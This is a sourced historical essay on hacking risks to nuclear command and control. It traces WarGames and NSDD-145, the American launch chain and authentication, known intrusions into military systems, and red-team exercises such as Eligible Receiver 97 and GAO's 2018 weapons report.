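# Computer takeover of nuclear weapons: the historical record since WarGames, and what a forged launch order could do

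## The film WarGames and how a real launch order travels

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on, orders and prevents the use of its nuclear weapons. The system must launch weapons reliably when the lawful leader orders it and must never launch them otherwise, and most measures that make one of these easier make the other harder. These systems have used computers for decades, and for decades people have worried that a fault, an intruder or an unsupervised machine might start a war that no leader ordered. The popular picture of that danger still comes largely from the film WarGames.

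*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. It begins with a drill in which underground missile officers receive what they take for a real launch order, and many refuse to turn their keys. Engineers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, then replace the officers with a computer that runs simulated wars around the clock. David Lightman, a Seattle teenager, is dialling the phone numbers of a Californian town in search of a games company when he reaches this computer instead. He guesses a password and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer shows the game's Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, and the staff believe it is real. They hold back their retaliation until bases on the supposed target list report that nothing has hit them. The computer then starts guessing the launch codes to fire the missiles itself, and gives up only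 after playing many rounds of noughts and crosses, and then of simulated nuclear war, without finding a winner.

The plot combines two largely separate dangers. In the first, false information on their screens could lead officers to launch missiles. An intruder who causes this controls no weapon, because the officers still hold the keys. In the second, a machine has replaced the silo crews and needs only a guessable code to launch. Engineers create this second danger by replacing the crews before Lightman ever uses his modem. Had the officers kept their keys, the computer could have frightened them but not launched the missiles itself. The change had some basis in fact. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, had complained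 to him about Defense Department pressure to speed things up by taking people out of the loop.

### The president's question

President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened, as the Reagan Library's list of his screenings confirms. The account of what followed comes from *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. On 8 June, at a White House meeting about arms control, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official responsible for command and communications, and returned a week later to tell Reagan, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

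Other sources support parts of this story, which Kaplan (2016) drew from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. He writes that sixteen members of Congress were in the room, and a White House attendance memo (1983) lists sixteen. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that the president later raised it with a group of congressmen. The exchange with Vessey, including the widely quoted line, rests on Kaplan's account.

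Kaplan describes the question Vessey answered as whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had helped design NORAD's software, had told the film's writers that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open, and that anyone who dialled the right number could get in. In Kaplan's account, neither Vessey nor Ware claims that an intruder could launch a missile, although people tend to assume that Vessey's answer covered this.

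The resulting policy was National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984 and the White House published as *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It describes government computers and communications as highly susceptible to interception and unauthorised access, and says that foreign states, terrorist groups and criminals have the means to exploit them. It set up a steering group of senior officials and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager for the security of these systems. The released text does not mention nuclear weapons, though one passage remains secret. David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly modelled Lightman, claimed in the oral history that intruders could have reached weapons before the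 film and that the government then put more humans in the loop, but the released text mentions neither.

The film's influence on policy is uncertain. Kaplan credits Reagan's question with prompting the memos and working groups that led to NSDD-145. A routing note in a CIA file, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), shows that a small group met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after the question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group's draft added computers to the old policy, which the note describes as a significant change of scope. The timing fits Kaplan's account, but it would also fit a routine revision that was coming anyway, and the note doesn't mention the film. Weinberg flatly denied that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons.

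The film's effect on Congress is easier to see. Lawmakers watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on computer crime, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), and the law they passed grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still the main American anti-hacking statute. Congress also cut back the NSA's role because it disliked having an intelligence agency oversee civilian computers. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version of the directive, *National Security Directive 42*, in July 1990.

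### From warning to firing

In the film one computer receives the warning, makes the decision and fires the missiles. The real American chain spreads these jobs over many people in several places. Bruce Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), set out the sequence; he studied nuclear command at Princeton University and campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, added detail on the last steps. When the United States believes that it is under attack, the chain runs like this:

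1. Satellites and ground radars report missile launches. Early-warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. A missile from the far side of the world takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine lying closer in takes about 15.
2. An emergency conference links the president by secure line with the main advisers and with the head of Strategic Command, the military command in charge of American nuclear forces, who explains the options. In some high-threat cases that briefing may last 30 seconds.
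3. The president decides, usually by picking a prepared option from the satchel known as the football, and may have six minutes or less to do it. Advisers can argue, but the president needs nobody's consent. The defence secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to a common belief.
4. The president proves his or her identity. A duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre issues a challenge, and the president answers it from a laminated card, the "biscuit".
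5. The command centre turns the choice into a launch order, the message that tells a crew to fire and lets it check that the order is genuine. The order goes over several channels at once, straight to the crews. This takes a couple of minutes.
6. Each crew opens a safe and compares a code inside with the code in the message.
7. If the two match, the crew uses a second code from the message to unlock the weapons that the president's option calls for.
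8. At least two officers, acting together, fire.

An order to strike first would skip the warning and could follow days of discussion, but the steps from the decision onward are the same.

Senior commanders receive the launch order at the same moment as the crews, so they are poorly placed to catch a bad one. Blair thinks a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late. The conference is also an unreliable check, because in exercises and in real incidents involving missile launches by North Korea and other countries, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

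The president's card only proves the president's identity to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's command centre and a few alternates hold the codes that authenticate an order to a crew and unlock its missiles. A match at step 6 therefore shows the crew that the message came from someone who holds those codes, and the crew infers from this that the president decided to launch. A forger could in principle target either of two separate identity checks, one between the president and the command centre and the other between the command centre and the crew.

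Silos can launch missiles faster than submarines can. Minuteman crews, who control the American land-based missiles, can finish their launch checklist in a little over a minute, and Blair estimated in 2018 that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. In their later article, Blair and colleagues say silo crews need two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire, and submarine crews 15 to 20. On a missile submarine, which carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles and hides at sea, two senior officers must also take the firing key from a separate safe before launch. The submarine has to move to launch depth, and it fires its missiles about 15 seconds apart. Blair adds that if submarines received an order without the alert level having risen first, they would surface to confirm that it was valid. Bombers are slower still and need about eight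 hours just to get near their targets.

A submarine at sea can also wait out an attack for months, while a silo stays in a place the enemy knows. That difference is the reason for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an enemy attack and before it lands. Official policy has long been that the United States could absorb a first strike and then retaliate. But General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that "at the operational level it was never accepted", and that planners built a process which pushed the president towards firing before the enemy's warheads landed. Military slang for this is "jamming" the president. Blair wrote that exercises still featured it in 2018, although President Barack Obama had told the Pentagon to rely on it less. Launch on warning makes a false warning, a report of an attack that isn't happening, so dangerous because a country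 that waits for the first explosion before firing can discover its mistake when none comes.

### Codes, locks and second persons

Authentication uses secret codes to check that a message comes from its claimed sender. Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) illustrates this with a toy example. A commander and a subordinate agree that orders will be three-digit numbers. An even number means one target and an odd number means another, and an order is genuine only if it leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The only numbers below 1,000 that pass are 12, 349 and 686. An impostor who knows the scheme but not the secret remainder has about one chance in 337 of getting an order accepted. A faster computer would not help, because every remainder is equally likely and the impostor can only guess.

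The same toy scheme fails if the enemy can intercept a genuine order and alter it on the way. If the order is 12, adding 337 gives 349, which passes the check and sends the missiles to the other country. A designer has to guard against invented messages and altered ones separately, and has to retire each key after a single use. Done properly, this gives protection that no amount of computing power can break. But a thief who obtains the key can send false orders that pass the check.

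The United States began putting locks on its nuclear weapons out of fear that people with access to them might use them without authorization. In 1962, some months before the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported that the country kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries under token guard. At one airfield, a loaded aircraft stood ready with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 weapons then dispersed to NATO commands. This led to the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. The locks spread slowly. Anderson notes that about twenty years after development began, half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks.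 He also repeats Blair's claim that the air force kept the Minuteman code at eight zeros until 1977, and others' reply that this was only one of several codes.

According to Blair and colleagues, technicians open the permissive action links on missile warheads before mounting them, because the links are meant to protect warheads in storage and transit. The code that arrives with a launch order opens a different lock, one that keeps the crew from firing. Blair dates these launch-time locks to 1970 for bombers, 1977 for silos and 1997 for submarines, so throughout the Cold War an American submarine crew needed no outside code to release its missiles.

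A selective unlock code frees particular missiles for particular targets, while a universal code frees everything. A president who feared losing contact might send the universal code so that commanders could carry on alone. After that, according to Blair and colleagues, crews and command centres could launch further strikes without the president's approval until someone physically delivered new codes. Delivery often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for a submarine that has to return to port first. Blair and colleagues are describing a nuclear war already under way, but their account also implies that the chain is most secure against forged orders before the first genuine order is sent.

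The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to act together at each critical step. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must each turn a key. Nobody may approach a nuclear weapon alone. The rule does not apply to the president, the only person in the system who can act alone.

Mathematics can extend the rule beyond pairs. Suppose the secret code is a point on a vertical axis, a line runs through it at a random angle, and each cabinet minister holds a different point on that line. One minister can't find the code, because countless lines run through a single point, but any two can draw the line and read the code where it crosses the axis. If the line lies in a tilted plane and each general holds a point on that plane, three generals, or two generals and a minister, can also recover the code. Anderson traces the interest in such schemes to fears from the late 1970s that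 a Soviet strike on Washington would leave the arsenal intact but nobody able to use it.

Adding more checkers prevents fewer errors when they rely on each other. If five people each miss one error in ten, and they work independently, all five should miss the same error only one time in 100,000. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Storage handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and a navigator were all supposed to catch the mistake, but nobody did for 36 hours because each relied on the others.

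Other countries control launches differently. Britain worried that if its submarine commanders needed a code from home, an attack might destroy whoever was meant to send it. Its submarines therefore carry the arming material in safes the officers control, along with a letter from the Prime Minister on when to use the weapons, and the officers can fire if they agree among themselves. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase linked to the command network, and the General Staff passes orders down. It is not publicly known how far the other two must agree with the president. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending a launch order after the leadership is dead. A Soviet requirement for shared consent mattered in October 1962, when the captain of the submarine B-59 thought he was under attack and wanted to fire a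 nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

### What an intruder could do to the chain

News stories about militaries use the word "hacked" for very different events. Kaplan describes how an intruder inside a network can read its contents, disrupt or erase them, deceive the officials who rely on them and, where computers run machinery, command the machinery. Of these four levels of intrusion, only commanding amounts to control of a weapon. An intruder who copies a missile's blueprints has done real harm but is no closer to launching it. Success at one level doesn't imply success at the next, because the computer that stores the blueprints may have no connection to the one that fires the missile. Engineers often separate such computers deliberately with an air gap, which physically isolates a computer system from the internet and other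 outside networks.

An attacker has three options against the launch chain. One is to send a crew a forged launch order, which looks genuine but which nobody with authority has issued. This comes closest to commanding the weapon, but it still depends on deceiving people, because a crew has to accept the message and turn the keys. Blair cited "deceptive presidential commands and authentications" as one reason for having the defence secretary confirm a first-use order.

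An attacker could instead forge a warning without touching any codes. The deceived president would then give a real order, using a real card and real codes, and crews would correctly follow it. No check on the launch order can catch this, because the order is valid. This is the first danger in *WarGames*. Anderson considers whether commanders can believe what they see on their screens a vital question, even for a country whose command channel cannot be tampered with.

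The last option is to block a genuine order by disrupting communications. Cryptography offers little defence, since a code that proves a message authentic cannot make it arrive. Blocking an order does not directly launch a missile, but a government whose command links fail in a crisis may think an attack has begun. Anderson notes that in 2018 the Trump administration changed American doctrine to allow nuclear first use in response to an attack on such links. Fear of being cut off also affects how states delegate authority in peacetime. Presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders wide advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which the United States rolled back at the end of the Cold War. Such delegation makes it harder to disable an arsenal by cutting communications, but it also gives a forger more people to impersonate.

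## Recorded break-ins to military systems

No well-documented break-in has given an outsider control of significant firepower. Hackers have read military files since the 1980s and have sometimes wiped them. Governments have wrecked machinery that another country could have used to make a nuclear bomb. Intruders reportedly commanded a British military satellite in 1999 and a German missile battery in 2015. Those incidents would resemble the plot of *WarGames* more closely, but the evidence for both is poor.

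### Hackers who read and wiped files

The first famous case came within weeks of the film. In late June 1983 members of the 414s, a small group of Milwaukee teenagers, dialled into a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, a centre of American nuclear weapons research. Murphy (1984), in his computing magazine column *Telecommunications talk*, wrote that they went through Telenet, a network that connected callers to the computers of subscribing institutions, and tried the standard passwords that manufacturers use during installation. An acquaintance of the boys told Murphy that many big institutions had never changed these passwords.

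Los Alamos said the material was neither classified nor about its staff, and refused to say more. The break-in at a New York cancer hospital had more effect, because the intruder crashed a computer that doctors across the country used to double-check radiation doses. It was down for five minutes.

Neal Patrick, the group's 17-year-old spokesman, testified to a House committee on 26 September 1983, as did the laboratory's head of operational security. According to *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, Patrick was a fan of *WarGames* and had hoped to play video games on the Los Alamos network, much as Lightman does in the film. "I realised I was doing something wrong when the FBI showed up," he told the committee, as quoted in The National's interview with him (2025). The 414s had shown that the film was right about passwords, but the laboratory's account does not connect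 the computer they reached to a weapon.

Three years later an intruder deliberately sought military secrets. Clifford Stoll, who looked after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed a tiny discrepancy in the accounts. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that he needed three days to trace it to someone connecting over the telephone lines. He then left the intruder's access open and watched. The intruder was using Berkeley's computers to reach Milnet, a network that linked military bases, defence plants and universities, and was searching for words such as "nuclear", "ICBM" and "NORAD".

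Over ten months, Stoll (1988) watched an intruder attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. Most of the targets belonged to the military or its contractors. The intruder was a German named Markus Hess. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Andrew Futter (2016) says Hess was working for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, which badly wanted to know about Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Futter treats the episode as the start of nuclear espionage by computer. Hess reached the first of the four levels of intrusion, reading, and a spy had no obvious use for the others.

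Teenagers and amateurs kept breaking into military computers through the 1990s. The article *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace* lists a 15-year-old Croatian who broke into computers at an American air base on Guam in 1997, and an Israeli calling himself "The Analyzer" who allegedly broke into Pentagon computers with help from Californian teenagers. It also says that Dutch hackers stole information on American troop movements during the Gulf War and offered it to Iraq, which thought the offer was a hoax and turned it down. Futter says only that people feared the Dutch group was looking for nuclear secrets and missile data to sell to Saddam Hussein.

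The break-in at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), India's main nuclear laboratory, did more damage. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Within weeks, three teenagers from the group Milworm entered the centre's computers in protest and replaced its home page with a picture of a mushroom cloud. Outlook India's *Milworm Bites BARC* reported their claims that they had copied five megabytes of material, including scientists' emails and test results, and erased at least two of the centre's eight servers. They got in through a flaw that had had a fix available for months, and the centre had connected its internet server to its internal network.

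BARC denied losing anything sensitive. The hackers then sent copies of the data to independent observers, who seem to have confirmed much of the hackers' account. The government took the attack seriously enough to put it before the council that ran India's research network. Business Standard's *Doe Calls Meet On Internet Security* (1998) lists the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the head of military research among those due to attend the meeting. The hackers read BARC's data and, if the claim about the erased servers is true, also disrupted its systems.

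Milworm's route into the Indian nuclear laboratory was arguably more dangerous than anything the group took. The hackers covered their tracks by going through computers in Turkey and then three American military servers, so the laboratory's logs would have made the break-in look like a US military attack, days or weeks after a nuclear test. India didn't draw that conclusion, but a government in the middle of a crisis might have less time to check.

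Government hackers have taken far more than teenagers have. Futter's list includes Moonlight Maze, an operation revealed in 1999 and probably Russian, which took thousands of files and reached deep into the Pentagon's systems. In 2005 hackers with suspected links to the Chinese army searched American military systems for nuclear secrets and other information. In 2011 investigators found a data-stealing program aimed at contractors building Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. At the end of 2020 it emerged that hackers had planted malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warheads, received the update. Heeley says in *Can You Hack a Nuke?*, an episode of her security podcast, that the intruders stole information for months before anyone realised.

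An air gap doesn't reliably keep spies out either. In 2008 malicious software got into classified American military networks from an infected memory stick, which, in Futter's account, somebody had left in a car park. The program, which its finders attributed to Russia, contained a beacon for sending out large amounts of stolen data. One careless person can carry a file across the gap, but an intruder who wants to operate equipment in real time usually needs continuous two-way communication with it, which is harder to maintain.

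In all these cases, the intruders only read data or, at most, disrupted systems. But an intruder who copies a map of a network may be planning to come back. Futter points out that spying and preparation for sabotage look much the same to the victim, and that one can turn into the other without warning.

### The British satellite and other claims of control

In late February 1999 the newspaper *Sunday Business* reported that hackers had seized one of Britain's four military communications satellites, changed its course, and demanded money to stop interfering. HPCwire (1999) republished the Reuters account of the story, which rested entirely on unnamed security sources. The satellites belonged to Skynet, a network whose users included Britain's nuclear forces. As reported, this was the fourth level of intrusion, command of a military machine.

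The Ministry of Defence first refused to comment, then called the story "complete nonsense" and said all its satellites were where they should be. The denial appears in a BBC report that Farber (1999), in *more on UK satellite*, forwarded to his mailing list. Paul Beaver of Jane's, a publisher of defence information, told the BBC that he could not see how anyone could have done it, because the control system was a closed loop with no connection to the internet. He said an outsider would have to get in the way of the control beam or transmit from somewhere else with enough power for others to notice.

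The BBC report wrongly argues that the beam spreads only three centimetres for every 10,000 kilometres, so an interceptor would need to build a tower in south-west London. A microwave beam that narrow would need a dish thousands of kilometres wide. Beaver's point about the closed system doesn't depend on this figure, though he said the ministry was privately looking into a possible leak through the American system.

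David Levy, whose company tested clients' security by hacking into them, doubted the denial, telling the BBC, "They would say that, wouldn't they?" That is a fair point about ministries in general, but this one repeated its denial in Parliament, where a false statement would have had consequences. Hansard's *UK Military Communication Satellites* records Lord Hoyle telling the House of Lords, on the government's behalf, that there had been no unauthorised access to the satellite system and that its control links were separate from any public network. In February 2000 a defence minister told the Commons that his department had no evidence of any successful outside break-in to its computers in five years, though he admitted that two websites holding unclassified information had been corrupted (Hansard, 2000).

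The accusation also changed as it spread. *Sunday Business* reported that the hackers had moved the satellite. A later *Telegraph* report, which survives in LinuxSecurity's *British hackers attack MoD satellite*, said they had altered the channels that carried military messages, television and telephone calls, and that they had been traced to the south of England. Down To Earth's *Satellite hacking* (1999) confirms that Scotland Yard investigated, but officers there described an allegation about several international sites, some of which might include military installations. A police inquiry into a blackmail claim doesn't show that the blackmailer could carry out his threat. Most likely, somebody made a threat and no satellite was moved.

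A later, better-sourced claim came from a US congressional commission on relations with China. It reported that hackers, probably working from China, had interfered in 2008 with two American government satellites that photograph and measure the Earth. According to Information Age, the interference lasted 12 minutes for Landsat-7 and two minutes for Terra AM-1. Paul Marsh, a satellite communications enthusiast quoted in the same article, doubted both this story and the Skynet one, partly because jamming a satellite is easy to trace.

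Satellites and radio-controlled drones have no crew on board and carry out any command that passes their checks. Someone who could forge those commands would not have to persuade a crew, as the sender of a forged launch order must. But a hijacker would gain only the craft's own capabilities. A drone would provide at most the weapons it carries, and a communications satellite would provide a radio relay. If the Skynet story had been true, the hackers could have cut one of the channels to Britain's nuclear forces, but they could not have used the satellite to fire a weapon.

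### Sabotage by governments

Futter divides attacks on nuclear systems into disabling attacks, which stop weapons or communications from working, and enabling attacks, which help cause a launch or an explosion. Nearly all the reported sabotage by governments is disabling. This fits their motives, since a government that breaks into an enemy's missile system wants the missiles to fail and has no reason to launch them, especially at its own cities.

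In Futter's earliest example, from the 1980s, the CIA learned what technology the Soviet Union was trying to obtain and arranged for it to receive doctored versions. The CIA did not need to break in to any system, and some of the defective computer chips it supplied this way ended up in military equipment. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, later claimed that the operation caused a huge explosion on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. A KGB veteran denied this, and the extent of the operation is still disputed.

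Israel's air raid on Syria in 2007 is the best-known case of possible deception. Israeli F-15s and F-16s, which are not stealth aircraft, bombed a suspected nuclear site at al-Kibar without Syrian air defences detecting them. The magazine *Aviation Week* attributed this to a program called Suter, which supposedly let its operators see what Syrian radars detected, take over as the system's administrators, and point the sensors away from the approaching aircraft.

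Futter repeats this account but calls the use of Suter "alleged" and says that nobody outside knows exactly how it worked. The attackers might have beamed code into the radar from the air, compromised the system beforehand, or simply used ordinary jamming. In 2011 American officials debated breaking into Libya's military networks to stop its radars passing targets to missile batteries, so they at least thought something similar was feasible. If the Suter story is right, Israel deceived Syria's operators and to some extent commanded their radars, but all the firepower was Israel's own.

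Stuxnet is the strongest case of an attacker controlling machinery. It was a family of malicious programs, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that attacked the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. According to Futter, the first version interfered with the valves that let uranium gas into the centrifuges, and a later one changed the speed at which they spun. One of the attack's architects told the journalist David Sanger that the Iranians were supposed to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence" for the malfunctions.

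The computers at Natanz were isolated from outside networks. Futter thinks Stuxnet probably got in on a memory stick or something similar, carried by an employee who didn't know it was infected. Heeley says more definitely that somebody walked in and plugged in infected hardware. Heeley credits Stuxnet with setting Iran back by years, while Futter says it delayed any Iranian bomb, perhaps only temporarily. In 2016, Futter could name no other cyberattack that had directly damaged a nuclear facility.

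Stuxnet shows that software can break equipment behind an air gap, which should worry anyone who relies on the gap alone. The attack took years and a great deal of expertise, and the attackers first spent a long time spying on the plant and mapping its controls. It broke centrifuges, which only spin uranium, so even complete control of them would not let an intruder fire a weapon.

The evidence from North Korea is thinner. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, write that the United States has reportedly infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail. Futter mentions rumours of American attacks on the country's nuclear programme, and the press report he cites describes one that failed. New missiles often fail without interference, so a run of failed tests doesn't prove sabotage. If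 the reports are true, these attacks would have disrupted the missiles themselves, which Stuxnet did not do, but they would still have been the kind of sabotage that keeps missiles on the ground.

The Patriot case is the only one here in which outsiders supposedly gave orders to a weapon. In July 2015 technology news sites reported that hackers had broken into a German battery of Patriot air-defence missiles stationed in Turkey, and that it had carried out "unexplained" commands. Germany denied it. Unal and Lewis repeat the report, citing two such sites, one of which phrased the claim as a question in its headline. They don't say who the hackers were or what the commands did. The case would be the most important on the list if it were well supported, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

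Terrorists, unlike governments, might want to start a war between other people. But Futter expects destructive attacks to remain mostly the work of powerful states, so the groups with a motive to cause a launch tend to lack the means. That could change. Unal and Lewis worry that hackers and organised criminals increasingly work together, and that criminals and terrorists already do so in smuggling radioactive material. Futter also repeats a claim that hackers tried to compromise a radio channel that the US Navy once used to send launch approval to submerged submarines.

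### Why the record is incomplete

Militaries that have been hacked have good reasons to keep quiet. Futter compares military organisations to banks, which hate to admit they have been robbed and hate even more to explain how. A nuclear power has an extra reason, because its weapons deter only as long as enemies believe they will work. Announcing that intruders had reached the missile controls would raise doubts about the missiles and alert the intruders that they had been found.

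Attackers also keep quiet, because a spy who boasts loses access, and a saboteur can go on damaging equipment as long as the victim blames faulty parts. If Stuxnet had worked exactly as its designers hoped, the public record would not include it. A former senior official told Futter in an interview that Western attempts to undermine Soviet strategic systems by computer were widespread as early as the 1980s, and that many of those systems "could have been compromised had it been ordered". Nobody can check this single anonymous recollection. If it is accurate, published histories contain almost nothing about the most serious intrusions of the Cold War.

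Victims sometimes don't know about a break-in. The agencies that installed the compromised SolarWinds update didn't notice for months. Unal and Lewis warn that tampering with targeting information or commands might stay hidden until launch. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said he was confident that American nuclear command and control had no significant vulnerability that worried him, but in another interview he admitted that "we don't know what we don't know".

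This silence also distorts the existing record. The Milworm break-in is known because the teenagers behind it wanted attention and mailed out the proof, and Hess's because a stubborn administrator watched him for months and then published an account. Most of the known victims are American, and Unal and Lewis note that very little information is available about the weapons systems of the other nuclear states. A short list of break-ins to Russian, Chinese or Pakistani nuclear systems is therefore weak evidence of how many there have been. Official tests, in which a government lets its own teams attack its weapons, fill a small part of the gap.

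A launch is much harder to hide than an intrusion. In the spring of 2022 an Indian missile accidentally flew into Pakistan. It carried no nuclear warhead, though Pakistan could not know that, and it crashed near a town without hurting anyone. Heeley recounts that Pakistan scrambled jets and demanded an explanation, and that India said nothing for two days. India then blamed a technical fault, soon changed its explanation to human error, and discharged several officers. The world learned of the launch because the missile came down in another country. There is no evidence that a hacker was involved, but the world had to rely on India's account of the cause.

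The lack of a public case is therefore stronger evidence against some events than others. If an outsider had fired a large missile, other governments would probably have seen it, so the absence of any such report is fairly good evidence that it hasn't happened. But an intruder who reached a launch system, looked around and left would have produced nothing for anyone else to see, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

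## Tests in which authorised teams attacked weapon systems

Military forces also use teams, known as red teams, to attack their own systems as an enemy would. Red teams record how far they got, which real intruders rarely do. American red teams have taken control of weapon systems under development, in one case within a day. But no public report describes a red team firing a weapon, or names a nuclear system that one took over.

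### Eligible Receiver, 1997

The Pentagon's first large test of this kind got its legal basis from the policy that followed *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the director of the NSA, spent a year seeking permission to attack the military's own networks. NSA lawyers pointed to National Security Directive 42, a revision of Reagan's order, which allowed such tests if the defence secretary consented in writing. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016), an extract from Kaplan's book, reports that the lawyers' one restriction was that the team could use only equipment and software that anyone could buy, not the NSA's secret tools.

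The exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, began on 9 June 1997. In the scenario, North Korean and Iranian hackers wanted the United States to lift sanctions. The organisers only simulated the attack on power grids and emergency telephone lines, but the 25-member NSA team actually broke into the military's networks. The organisers had set aside two weeks, but according to Kaplan, the team penetrated the entire defence network in four days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides, says only that the team got into "many computer systems".

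The methods were simple. Many computers had no password, and others used "password" or "12345". Team members searched through rubbish bins for more passwords. The intelligence directorate of the Joint Staff held out longest, until a team member phoned, claiming to be from the Pentagon's IT department, and the person who answered gave him the password.

The team left only a marker on most computers, but on others it wiped disks, sent false emails and completely changed the content of messages in transit. One officer emailed his commander, "I don't trust my command-control", and the team intercepted that too. The team had therefore achieved the first three levels of intrusion, which are reading, disrupting and deceiving.

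Kaplan's most alarming claim is that on the first day the team hacked the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon centre that sends out launch orders. The Joint Chiefs' slides list it as a priority target but don't show how far the team got. Kaplan doesn't describe anyone obtaining launch codes or sending an order to a crew, and he doesn't say which of the centre's computers the team entered. They may have been only ordinary office computers, but an intruder who could alter ordinary messages there might still mislead the people advising a president in a crisis.

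The public record of the exercise is still incomplete. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) used newly released documents to show that the exercise also included physical attacks, such as the staged hijacking of a ship. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said in a video made after the exercise that the team had done only about 30% of what it could have.

Kaplan reports that only one person in the department responded effectively to the attack, a technical officer in a Marine unit who noticed something odd and unplugged his server. When the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, later asked a room of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, nobody knew. The team had also found real intruders, using French internet addresses, in the same networks. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending networks, which eventually grew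 into today's Cyber Command.

### GAO's 2018 report on weapons

Eligible Receiver tested the networks that commanders use to communicate. The main public source on tests of the weapons themselves is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff read reports of security tests that the Pentagon carried out on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed testers and officials from nine weapons programmes. In nearly all the major systems tested during development, the testers found flaws serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission.

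A two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw in real time, and could manipulate the system while watching how they reacted. This is close to the first danger in *WarGames*, in which officers can't trust their screens. A third team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

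In the report's best-known example, one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker can spend months or years on a system and won't care whether a password takes hours or days to break. GAO kept the example to show how little effort the team had needed. Other teams used default passwords, as the 414s had in 1983. They found these passwords on the internet, and nobody had changed them after installing the commercial software.

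Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. One system's software correctly detected the intruders, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team made a system reboot, its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway.

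Known flaws also went unfixed. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and a test team used uncorrected ones to take control of the system. Updating a weapon's software is harder than updating an office computer, since a bad update could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months.

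Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could physically reach it, such as visitors touring a ship.

GAO uses "weapon system" for aircraft, ships and combat vehicles, and also for radios and satellites. To protect secrets, it did not say which system each example came from. The two-person team that gained "full control of a weapon system" may therefore have taken over a missile launcher or communications equipment.

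All these results are dated. The weapons were designed before about 2014, and many people GAO interviewed said the Pentagon paid little attention to weapon cybersecurity until then. The testers examined the weapons during development, so programmes had a chance to fix the flaws before the weapons entered service.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic, complaining that testers had asked for details of a system's design and had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Testers and NSA officials replied that real attackers don't have a test team's limits on time and money, and that the extra help made up for those limits when the team was imitating a skilled opponent.

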